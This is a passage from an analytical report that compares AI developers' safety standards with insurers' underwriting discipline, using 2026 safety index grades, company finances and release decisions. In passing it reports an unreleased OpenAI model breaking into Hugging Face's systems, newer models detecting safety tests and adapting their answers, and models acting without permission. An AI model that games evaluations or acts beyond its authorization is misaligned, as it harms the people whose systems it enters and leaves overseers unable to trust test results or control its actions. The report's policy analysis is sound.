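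OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had held back GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier, which supports the reply. Robinson himself said his former colleagues "try to make good choices", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

Robinson mainly complained that OpenAI kept using the same method as the stakes rose. That criticism could be fair even if OpenAI worked just as hard on safety in 2026 as in 2023. He and Coxon are probably not typical, since people who resign in protest are usually among the most worried. But employees who stay have reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak shortly before Robinson's essay appeared. Nobody has reported a connection with his resignation, but the dismissals could discourage others from speaking.

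### Do independent ratings show a decline?

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index four times since November 2024. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts examined evidence on 37 indicators in six areas:

- risk assessment (6 indicators)
- current harms (9)
- safety frameworks (4)
- existential safety, meaning plans for preventing extreme outcomes such as a loss of control over AI (4)
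- governance and accountability (4)
- information sharing (10).

They graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The next table compares the overall grades with those from two earlier editions. The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which gives exact grades only for Anthropic and Meta.

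| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | D | F | 0.47 |
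| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | F | 0.33 |

The best-known companies improved between 2024 and 2025. Of the eight companies graded in both of the later editions, four then fell, three stayed the same and only Meta rose. Some of these changes may be very small. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02 points, and Meta reached its D+ by the same margin. DeepSeek's fall was larger. If the grade boundaries did not change, it lost more than half a point, from at least 1.0 to 0.47.

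The index measures what companies disclose better than what they do. More than a quarter of the indicators concern information sharing, and a company can raise its score by publishing more without testing its models more carefully. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The experts also choose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, six days before the launch of Claude Fable 5 and months before OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

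The experts grade against absolute standards, so a C+ should mean the same in each edition. But it is unclear whether those standards rise as models become more capable. If they do not, Anthropic could keep its C+ while its precautions became less adequate for the risks.

### Do newer and faster-growing developers score worse?

The three companies with an F, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023 and are the youngest of the nine. This fits the theory that firms with little reputation to lose take less care. But Anthropic, the next youngest, was founded in 2021 and has the highest grade, while Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are older and score poorly.

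Some of the low grades may reflect missing documents. A new company has had less time to write policies, and neither DeepSeek nor Mistral has published a full safety framework. xAI has published one, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. xAI also launched its coding model with a score well over the limit on the honesty test, which suggests that the low grades reflect more than missing documents.

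An assessment of the models themselves suggests something similar. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) reported large differences in how leading models behave when they act as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. DeepSeek and Mistral are known for such models.

Fast growth is not a reliable sign that an AI developer has become less careful. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, a Fortune article of November 2026, yet it has the best grade. Insurance customers often switch insurers to save money, but AI customers may switch because another model is better, so a developer can grow quickly without cutting any safeguards.

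Nine companies are also too few to separate the effects of age, country and openness. The insurance studies tested whether fast-growing insurers' own estimates of risk later proved too low, which the index cannot do.

### Why the question is hard to settle

Suppose a developer's tests catch 90 of the 100 serious faults in a model, and each missed fault does $1 million of harm. A year later, better tests catch 95 of 100, but the new model is more capable, and each missed fault does $10 million of harm. The expected harm has risen from $10 million to $50 million. Although the developer's testing has become stricter, its standard has loosened relative to the danger, as it did for the malpractice insurers that kept premiums flat while expected claims rose.

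The tests may also be getting less reliable. OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *AI safety*. A car insurer would have a similar problem if drivers were careful only when an examiner was in the car. Passing a test in 2026 may therefore be less reassuring than passing the same test in 2023, and a developer would need to test more to know as much as before.

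Insurers eventually find out how wrong their estimates were, but a developer that judges a model safe enough to release gets no final figure to check its judgment against, especially if the danger is a rare disaster. Suppose one developer's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a more careful developer's have a 0.1% chance. The careful developer has a 99% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the other has a 90% chance. An observer who saw ten years without a catastrophe would therefore learn almost nothing about which developer was more careful.

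Near misses happen often enough to be more informative than accidents. Developers could record how often a model acts without permission and how long staff take to stop it. One training run continued for two and a half hours after an alarm. Developers would also need to record how many hours their models ran and how closely staff monitored them. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a rise in near misses came from weaker safeguards, heavier use or better monitoring.

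## Would a downturn or a serious accident make AI developers stricter?

AI developers could learn to be more careful from near misses, but insurers have mostly learned by losing money. In two well-documented liability crises, insurers raised prices and reduced cover after discovering how much their old policies would cost them. AI share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, so AI developers may soon face a similar test. However, losing money has made some insurers careful and others reckless.

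### How two soft markets ended

The liability crisis of 1985 and 1986 followed a bad year for the whole industry. Gron and Lucas show that insurers' capital in 1984 was low compared with its average over the previous five years. It had also been low around the start of two earlier hard markets, in 1969–70 and 1975–76. Insurers then sharply raised their claims forecasts, as Harrington and colleagues found in malpractice insurance. Falling interest rates pushed premiums up further.

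The malpractice crisis of the early 2000s took longer to arrive. After inflation, median premium rates for three common specialties rose only 0 to 2% in 1996 and 1997. Insurers later had to raise their claims estimates for 1998 onward. In 1999, the industry faced about $130 in costs for every $100 in premiums, a margin of −30%. In December 2001, St. Paul, which sold malpractice insurance in 45 states, announced that it was leaving the business because of large losses. Several other insurers cut back, left or failed. In 2003, median premium rates rose 17 to 18%.

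Doctors in some states went on strike, threatened to move away or stopped offering certain high-risk services, but evidence that patients widely lost access to care is limited.

Higher prices did not keep insurers careful for long. Within about five years of the 1985–86 crisis, malpractice margins were negative again, even by the insurers' own first estimates. Changes to the market's structure lasted longer. Insurers kept the narrower claims-made policies, and the companies doctors had founded to replace departing insurers survived. In the early 2000s, insurers run by doctors were much less likely than commercial ones to leave a state.

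### Did lost capital or bad news raise prices?

According to Winter and Gron's capacity theory, insurers raise prices and sell less because they are short of capital. Industry-wide figures can't test this well because an unexpected rise in claims not only uses up capital but also shows that insurers will pay more in claims on future policies. Prices would therefore rise even if capital were plentiful.

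Danzon, Epstein and Johnson examined price increases and insurer departures by state during the malpractice crisis of the early 2000s. They found no evidence, according to Harrington and colleagues, that lost capital contributed to the price increases, but some evidence that it led insurers to leave. Upward revisions of claims estimates were associated with both price increases and departures.

This suggests that the insurers that stayed raised prices mainly because they had learned that claims would cost more. The evidence comes from one crisis in one kind of insurance, so it does not refute the capacity theory for 1985. But the finding matters for AI because a developer can run short of money without learning anything new about how dangerous its models are.

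Customers can also punish a weak insurer. Cummins and Danzon's version of the theory predicts that an insurer that loses capital can charge only a smaller margin, because its promise to pay is worth less. Its premiums may still rise if expected claims have risen. Epermanis and Harrington later found that insurers tended to lose premium income after rating downgrades, especially insurers that sold mainly to businesses.

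### Why a weakened firm may gamble

The moral-hazard theory predicts that some firms take more risk after losing money. In the earlier example, an insurer charged 90 for a policy whose claims were equally likely to be 60 or 140. If claims are 60, the owners gain 30. If claims are 140 and the insurer has less than 50 in capital, it fails. The owners then lose their capital *K* and the future profits *F* they would have earned. Their average result is

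(30 − *K* − *F*) ÷ 2

The underpriced policy therefore benefits them whenever *K* + *F* is below 30. An insurer with capital of 45 and no future profits to protect would lose 7.5 on average, so it should refuse the business. If a bad year costs it 25, it has 20 left and would gain 5 on average from the same policy. If it also had future profits worth 30 to protect, it would still refuse, because it would lose 10 on average.

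Both theories can therefore be right about different firms. After a moderate loss, an insurer with a lot left to lose has reason to sell less and choose its customers more carefully, while an insurer close to failure has reason to sell as much as it can. Many of the failed insurers in Bohn and Hall's study had done the latter.

### How much money do AI developers have?

Between October 6 and November 20, 2026, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 47.5% and the Nasdaq Composite index fell 17.9%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Other technology companies postponed their public offerings, leaving Anthropic's as the only one on an autumn calendar that had been busy (KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*).

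Anthropic still raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Dina (2026) later put the total at $119.5 billion in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*. Anthropic's shares closed below the $83 offer price on November 24 (Faridi (2026), *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*) but had reached $124.17 by December 4 (TMTPost, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*).

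Anthropic's finances are also stronger than its third-quarter operating loss suggests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic made a profit, although its margin fell from 19% to 15%.

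Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, mostly on computing and infrastructure. But only $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the end of September, before the share sale, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

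OpenAI is in a weaker position. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its planned computing spending had already grown from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026).

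*Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, but the company had expected nearly 20% more. OpenAI has also reduced the amount it is trying to raise from investors. The table includes OpenAI's third-quarter results from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

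| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $567 million | About $13.5 billion |
| Latest fundraising | At least $81.3 billion raised | Seeking $20 billion, down from $30 billion |
| Long-term spending | $895.4 billion committed | $856 billion planned, for computing alone |

At this year's rate of spending, $20 billion would last OpenAI a little over five months. The insurance record suggests that investors can take time to regain confidence. In 1975 and 1976, insurers were short of capital but sold new shares only twice, raising $79 million, compared with 58 times in 1985 and 1986. Gron and Lucas think general stock market conditions may explain the difference. Of 137 share sales by insurers, 66 took place when companies in general were issuing many shares, and only 10 when they were issuing few.

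AI developers are also competing on price. According to Nolan, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Nolan suggests that Anthropic may have been responding to competitors' price cuts. Cheaper ways of running models could be another reason. These cuts came before most of the fall in share prices, so they do not show how developers will price their models when money is scarce.

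### Would a shortage of money slow releases or weaken tests?

If AI developers behaved as the capacity theory predicts, a developer with less money would buy less computing power and train new models less often. The slower schedule would give testers more time at a company that releases models as quickly as OpenAI, even if nobody there had become more cautious.

But an AI developer cannot shrink as easily as an insurer. An insurer that sells fewer policies soon has fewer new claims to cover and needs less capital. A developer that has committed to buying computing power must pay for it even if it delays a model, unless it can renegotiate the contract, so it has a reason to release the model and start earning. It could also save money by cutting safety research or testing time, in which case a slower release schedule would not mean stricter standards.

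The moral-hazard formula is somewhat reassuring about OpenAI, because investors are discussing a value of $1.25 trillion and its owners therefore have a great deal to lose. But most of that value depends on future profits, and if investors lost confidence in those profits, it would fall just as the company was running short of cash. Insurers that survive a crisis can usually expect higher prices, which give them more future profits to protect. AI developers that survived a downturn caused by doubts about demand could not expect the same increase.

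So far, Anthropic, the developer with more money, has made the clearest decision to slow down. It postponed training its next model in November, around the time of its share sale. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, before share prices began to fall in October. This fits the idea that firms with more to lose are more careful, but two decisions are too few to separate the effect of money from other differences between the companies.

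OpenAI's next few releases will be more informative. If it releases fewer models but keeps its tests and conditions for release, its behavior will fit the capacity theory better. If it shortens its tests or weakens those conditions while money is tight, that would suggest gambling, especially if better-funded rivals did not make similar cuts.

### What makes a firm learn from a loss?

Losses can make insurers stricter because the firms usually survive them, can trace them to particular policies and have to pay for them. St. Paul, for example, could see that it was losing money on malpractice insurance and stop selling it. These conditions may not hold for AI accidents.

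| | Underpriced malpractice policies | An AI model breaks into another company's systems | A released model helps someone make a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the industry survive and learn? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Is the cause easy to trace? | Yes, to individual policies | Often, if the developer keeps good records | Probably not |
| Does the responsible firm pay? | Yes, unless it fails | Partly, through lawsuits or lost customers | No more than it is worth |

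Suppose a developer could remove a fault by delaying a release for a month, which would cost it $100 million in sales. If it thinks releasing the model immediately carries a 5% chance of an accident, waiting makes financial sense only if the accident would cost it more than $2 billion. If an accident at a rival convinces the developer that the real chance is 20%, that threshold falls to $500 million.

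A rival's accident can make a developer stricter even if the developer loses nothing itself, much as insurers raised prices after learning that claims would be more expensive. But the developer has to find out about the accident, and even then it may decide not to delay a release if other people would bear most of the damage.

### What changed after the Hugging Face break-in?

The break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model is the clearest recent test, because the industry survived it and the responsible developer was known. OpenAI responded quickly, and by late September 2026 it had announced a rewrite of its safety framework and called for structured safety documentation during certain training runs.

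But OpenAI also released Astra within a month of saying that the model needed stronger safeguards. Even if those safeguards were ready, the new promises were a much smaller sacrifice than a long delay would have been.

OpenAI gave up more when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The break-in had made unauthorized behavior harder to dismiss, but OpenAI cited the model's own test results as its reason, so it might have held the model back even without the break-in.

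It is harder to tell whether rivals became stricter because of the break-in. The voluntary standards agreed with the White House in September and Anthropic's postponement in November both came after the break-in, but also after Jacob Coxon's resignation had increased public pressure on the industry. Neither is good evidence that other developers learned from OpenAI's accident to test more carefully.

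It is also too early to know how long any change will last. Less than four months had passed by early December, while malpractice insurers took about five years to return to negative margins after the crisis of 1985–86.

Some incidents remain secret, so rivals cannot learn from them. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation came amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that had not previously been public. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that in October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. OpenAI said it would cooperate constructively (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

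Researchers could use dated records of each incident, the changes that followed and the next few release decisions to determine whether a developer had become stricter and whether it stayed stricter when a rival released a new model.

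## Which insurers keep their standards, and what could AI developers learn from them?

Between 1986 and 1999, the US insurer National Indemnity let its premium income fall by 85% rather than match rivals' prices that were too low to make a profit. The company insures commercial vehicles and businesses' liability, and Berkshire Hathaway has owned it since 1967. Warren Buffett describes this period in his letter for 2004, printed in Berkshire Hathaway's *Annual Report* (2005), and writes that National Indemnity had no obvious advantages. Few customers knew its name, its costs weren't especially low, and it had never employed an actuary.

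| Year | Premiums ($ millions) | Underwriting profit as a share of premiums | Expenses as a share of premiums | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 366.2 | 30.7% | 25.9% | 403 |
| 1987 | 232.3 | 27.3% | 29.5% | 368 |
| 1988 | 139.9 | 24.8% | 31.7% | 347 |
| 1989 | 98.4 | 14.8% | 35.9% | 320 |
| 1990 | 87.8 | 7.0% | 37.4% | 289 |
| 1991 | 88.3 | 13.0% | 35.7% | 284 |
| 1992 | 82.7 | 5.2% | 37.9% | 277 |
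| 1993 | 86.8 | 11.3% | 36.1% | 279 |
| 1994 | 85.9 | 4.6% | 34.6% | 263 |
| 1995 | 78.0 | 9.2% | 36.6% | 258 |
| 1996 | 74.0 | 6.8% | 36.5% | 243 |
| 1997 | 65.3 | 6.2% | 40.4% | 240 |
| 1998 | 56.8 | 9.4% | 40.4% | 231 |
| 1999 | 54.5 | 4.5% | 41.2% | 222 |
| 2000 | 68.1 | 2.9% | 38.4% | 230 |
| 2001 | 161.3 | −11.6% | 28.8% | 254 |
| 2002 | 343.5 | 16.8% | 24.0% | 313 |
| 2003 | 594.5 | 18.1% | 22.2% | 337 |
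| 2004 | 605.6 | 5.1% | 22.5% | 340 |

The profit column gives Berkshire's estimates at the end of 2004. Buffett thought the figures up to 1999 were probably close to final, but warned that those for 2003 and 2004 could change significantly. By these estimates, National Indemnity made an underwriting profit in every year of its long decline. When prices rose again, its premiums grew elevenfold in five years with only about 50% more staff.

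Buffett thinks fear of layoffs leads employees to accept bad prices. They tell themselves the company must keep its staff and sales agents together until the market recovers. National Indemnity therefore promised that nobody would lose a job because sales had fallen. Its workforce still shrank by about 4.5% a year from 1986 to 1999, slowly enough for retirements and resignations to account for it. The promise also made the company careful about hiring in good years.

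Keeping those employees raised the insurer's expenses from 26% of premiums to 41%. On the premiums of 1999, the extra 15 points came to about $8 million, which its owner, Berkshire, could easily afford. Berkshire held $43 billion in cash at the end of 2004. An independent insurer that lost 85% of its premiums might not have survived until the recovery.

The starting year also makes the decline look more impressive, because premiums had just jumped from $62.2 million to $366.2 million in the hard market of 1985 and 1986. The 1999 figure was only about a third below that of 1980. Roughly three-quarters of the underwriting profit from 1986 to 1999 came from the first three years, when prices were still high. In the previous soft market, National Indemnity had underwriting losses of 15% to 19% of premiums in each year from 1982 to 1984. Buffett writes that none of its four chief executives since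 1940 had given in to the pressure for volume, so willpower alone did not prevent those losses.

Buffett later said that a sound insurer should understand what could go wrong, estimate the cost cautiously, set a profitable price, and walk away if it cannot get that price (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). He thought many insurers did the first three but failed to walk away.

### Does expertise or ownership protect an insurer?

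Mutual insurers showed fewer signs of underpricing in the early 1980s, as did malpractice specialists in the late 1990s. This suggests that standards hold up better when owners would suffer from a failure and when staff know the business well. But insurers can dilute their expertise when competition is strong. *Underwriting Strategy and the Underwriting Cycle in Medical Malpractice Insurance* (Lei and Browne, 2017) found that in soft markets, malpractice insurers became less specialized, spread across more states, and concentrated less on states that cap damages.

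From 1992 to 2010, the typical insurer's malpractice share and the typical combined ratio moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.90. Looser choices accompanied the bad results and may have caused them. Lei and Browne also found that insurers with weakened capital chose their business more carefully, which is evidence against the idea that weakened firms usually gamble. The insurers closest to failure may behave differently.

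### GEICO, General Re and St. Paul

GEICO, a car insurer that now belongs to Berkshire, had lower costs than its rivals because it sold directly to drivers. By 1975 it had 4% of the US market. But the managers who took over after 1970 had underestimated claims and set aside too little for them. This made GEICO's costs look lower than they were, so the managers charged too little, and by 1976 the company was close to failure. Large price increases saved it but drove customers away. Its market share was 1.8% in 1980 and still only 1.9% in 1993. Car insurers learn about most claims quickly, so an insurer can deceive itself even without long delays.

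General Re, Berkshire's reinsurer, had long been admired for its discipline, but Buffett admits in a passage of the 2004 letter, reprinted by Insurance Journal (2005), that this discipline had lapsed for a time. Joe Brandon, who later took charge, achieved excellent results on the business of 2004, but rising claims from the years before his arrival offset them. Managers can therefore take credit for growth while their successors have to report the losses.

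St. Paul's record in malpractice insurance is a warning against treating slow growth as proof of discipline. Harrington and colleagues estimated that its malpractice premiums grew about 11% a year more slowly than those of otherwise similar insurers from 1994 to 1999. It also had a high financial rating. Yet in December 2001 it added $600 million to its malpractice reserves and announced it was leaving the malpractice business (Insurance Journal, *St. Paul Leaves Medical Malpractice Business*, 2001). It expected a malpractice loss of about $940 million for the year, according to Insurance Times.

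St. Paul may have lost some customers to cheaper rivals while still charging the others too little. A sharp rise in the cost of claims could have hurt even a careful insurer. Leaving did not end the losses. In January 2004 the company announced another $350 million charge for its old malpractice policies, according to Insurance Journal's *The St. Paul to Increase Med-Mal Reserves* (2004). The rest of its business was profitable, with a combined ratio of 91.7% for 2003.

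### Follow the market or let customers go?

Some actuaries think that refusing to follow the market is a mistake. Feldblum writes that insurers that ignored the cycle lost money and market share, though this is a practitioner's judgment without supporting figures. Feldblum also warns that if actuaries insist on prices based only on costs, their companies will stop listening to them. Safety staff at an AI company could lose influence in the same way if they objected to every release.

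National Indemnity still responded to the cycle, but it kept its standards steady and let its sales rise and fall with the market. An insurer that charged the same price throughout the cycle would lose customers in a soft market and charge less than it could in a hard one.

A short calculation shows when holding a price makes sense. In the earlier example, a policy priced at 110 had avoidable costs of 98, leaving 12 toward the insurer's other costs, and a rival charged 100. Matching the rival costs the insurer 10 for every customer it has, while refusing costs it 12 for every customer who leaves. Over one year, refusing is therefore better if

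share of customers who leave < price cut ÷ contribution per customer

Here the limit is 10 ÷ 12, or 83%. The earlier example concerned a single customer who was certain to leave, but an insurer that holds its prices may keep many of its customers. Now suppose the insurer has long contracts for offices and computers, so it avoids only 60 in costs when a customer leaves. Each customer then contributes 50, and the limit falls to 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. A firm with high fixed costs therefore has much more reason to give in.

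The insurance cases suggest that a firm can resist competition more easily if:

- it can shrink without failing
- its staff do not lose pay or jobs when they turn business away
- its owners accept years of lost growth
- its managers revise old estimates honestly and use the revisions in new decisions.

These conditions come from a few companies, and most of the evidence comes from one owner, so they are better used as questions to ask about AI developers than as rules.

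### Can AI developers afford to shrink?

Anthropic has much less room to shrink than National Indemnity had. By November 10, its long-term commitments had grown to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The part due within a year slightly exceeds a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. An 85% fall in revenue would leave Anthropic with about $10 billion a year.

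Some of these contracts are flexible. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the part that is conditional or can be terminated at $213.8 billion, about a quarter of the slightly lower total at the time. Anthropic also has savings. It sold almost all of the 980 million shares in its public offering itself (Anthropic, 2026), so it received nearly all the proceeds. Together with its earlier cash, investments and credit, the proceeds would cover the first year's obligations about three times.

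A developer that rents computing power for short periods pays more, but it can cut back sooner. The extra expense resembles National Indemnity's high overhead, which was the cost of being able to refuse business. The short-term computing behind Anthropic's third-quarter loss cost $5 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

A developer that delays a model need not lose 85% of its sales, because it can keep selling its existing models and use the same computers to run them. OpenAI could do this too, but its larger losses and planned spending mean a delay would become a financial problem sooner.

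### Do employees lose by saying no?

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. This is better than a bonus for each release, because shares also lose value if a bad release damages the company. But employees still don't bear the harm a release does to everyone else. Suppose a researcher owns $3 million of shares, delaying a model would lower the share price by 4%, and releasing it immediately has a 1% chance of destroying the company. The delay would cost the researcher $120,000, while the expected loss from releasing is $30,000. Many researchers would still choose the delay because they care about more than money, but their shares give them a financial reason to release.

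Job security is a separate problem. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed over an alleged leak wrote to the company's oversight bodies. They denied being its source and said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

The letter comes from people in a dispute with their former employer, and the dismissals did not concern a decision to delay a model. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for pacing AI development, so many were willing to take a public position. Still, employees who are unsure what they could be fired for may withhold or understate a bad test result. An AI developer could copy National Indemnity by promising that nobody will lose a job or bonus because a safety finding delays a release. It would also need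 clear rules on what employees may tell outside experts.

### Who can make a developer wait?

Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders. The company sold the public only one of its five classes of stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the rights of each class.

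| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company organized by the seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
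| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |

Classes T, F and E give their holders no right to profits. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. This structure lets the founders give up growth, as Buffett did, but does not require them to.

The Trust's power has grown since 2023, when it could choose only one of five directors and received advance notice of certain important board actions (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). But Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the share sale, that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees can together overrule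 the Trust. He sees it as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot build AI that improves itself. Owners who believe this have little reason to be patient. Yet Anthropic accepted at least a short delay in November, when it postponed training without waiting for an industry agreement.

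A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, but nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website by critics. These nine are supposed to put the mission first, but they also have duties to investors. The foundation's control rests partly on an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. An observer told Fortune that OpenAI might ask them to change the agreement if the structure made it difficult to go public.

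One of the two separate directors is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September and also serves on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. An overseer who says this publicly is less likely to approve risks out of politeness. But overseers also depend on the staff who assess models. Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI preparedness team* a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

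A board that can dismiss managers has real power, but replacing them may take longer than launching a model. Managers publicly explained the delays at both companies in 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether either oversight body would stop a release that management wanted. Dated records of what each body recommended and what managers did next would be better evidence than the body's formal powers.

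### Could a developer that falls behind come back?

National Indemnity could return after 13 years because liability policies change slowly and its rivals eventually had to charge more. A 13-year-old AI model would be obsolete, and customers might not leave a careless rival unless it had visibly harmed them. GEICO's case also shows that customers may be slow to return even after an insurer corrects its mistakes.

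A short delay is different because a developer can skip one model and keep competing, as OpenAI did. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that the company would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Days later, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*), but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

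Suppose two developers progress at the same speed and one waits two months. It will stay two months behind unless its rival uses the lead to win customers, data or investors and speed up. How much this delay matters depends on how fast both are progressing. If models double in capability every year, the developer that waited has a model about 11% less capable than its rival's. If they double every two months, its model is half as capable.

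That speed could increase. Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, although his own estimate ranges from several months to several years. If automation accelerates progress, a two-month delay will put a developer further behind than it does now, so developers would find it hardest to wait when their models were becoming dangerous most quickly.

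### A record of risk forecasts

AI developers could revise old estimates, as the insurers do, without first changing their ownership or pay. Before each release, a developer would forecast how often the model will cause a defined kind of problem. It would then publish revised estimates alongside the original after 6, 12 and 24 months. Anthropic could include these figures in its Risk Reports.

The following example is invented. The table shows what the developer knows in January 2029. Each number is a forecast of the model's average rate of serious unauthorized actions per 100 million hours of use over its first 24 months.

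| Model | Release date | Forecast at release | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2027 | 20 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| B | January 2028 | 20 | 25 | 32 | Not yet due |
| C | July 2028 | 20 | 26 | Not yet due | Not yet due |

A single bad forecast could be bad luck, since customers may use a model in ways nobody expected, but repeating it is harder to excuse. The developer forecast 20 for Model B in the same month that it raised its estimate for Model A to 30, and it forecast 20 again for Model C. If Models B and C follow Model A's pattern, their final figures will be about 38 and 39. A developer with a release limit of 30 would have approved all three models, and all three would have ended up over it.

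With enough releases, researchers could check whether forecasts were more optimistic when a rival had just launched a comparable model. This would test competitive pressure more directly than counting the days a developer spent on testing. Researchers could learn little from the record about very rare disasters, but developers could forecast warning signs of them, such as how often outside testers get around the safeguards.

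Developers could manipulate their forecasts, as insurers may sometimes manipulate their figures. Harrington and colleagues mention that insurers might adjust reported losses to smooth profits, and that profitable, growing insurers might overstate their first estimates to defer taxes. An AI developer that wanted to stay below a release limit would forecast too low, while one that only wanted its later revisions to look good would forecast too high. Publishing the forecasts and tying them to a release limit would discourage both kinds of manipulation, since a high forecast could delay the model and a low one would look bad later.

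A developer could also find fewer problems by monitoring less, or redefine "serious" after the release. Outsiders could guard against this by keeping a dated copy of the forecast and definitions, and by checking a sample of the model's activity themselves. OpenAI already works with groups that could do this. In November it began a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors would need access to the original incident records, because a company summary could repeat the company's mistakes.

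The easiest way for a developer to avoid updating a model's record might be to replace the model after five months, before the first revision is due. St. Paul had to keep adding to its malpractice reserves after it stopped selling the policies, and an AI developer should likewise keep updating a retired model's record as old incidents come to light. If the replacement is only slightly altered, its record should continue from the old one instead of starting again.

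## What can regulators and liability insurers do?

Insurers set their standards under some outside supervision. Regulators set capital requirements and check insurers' claims estimates, rating agencies grade their finances, and Lloyd's of London can reject a member's plans for the coming year. AI developers had little outside supervision until 2025. They now face laws in California and the European Union, and a US testing arrangement with secret rules. Some people also want liability insurers to police AI safety.

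### Making risky insurers hold more capital

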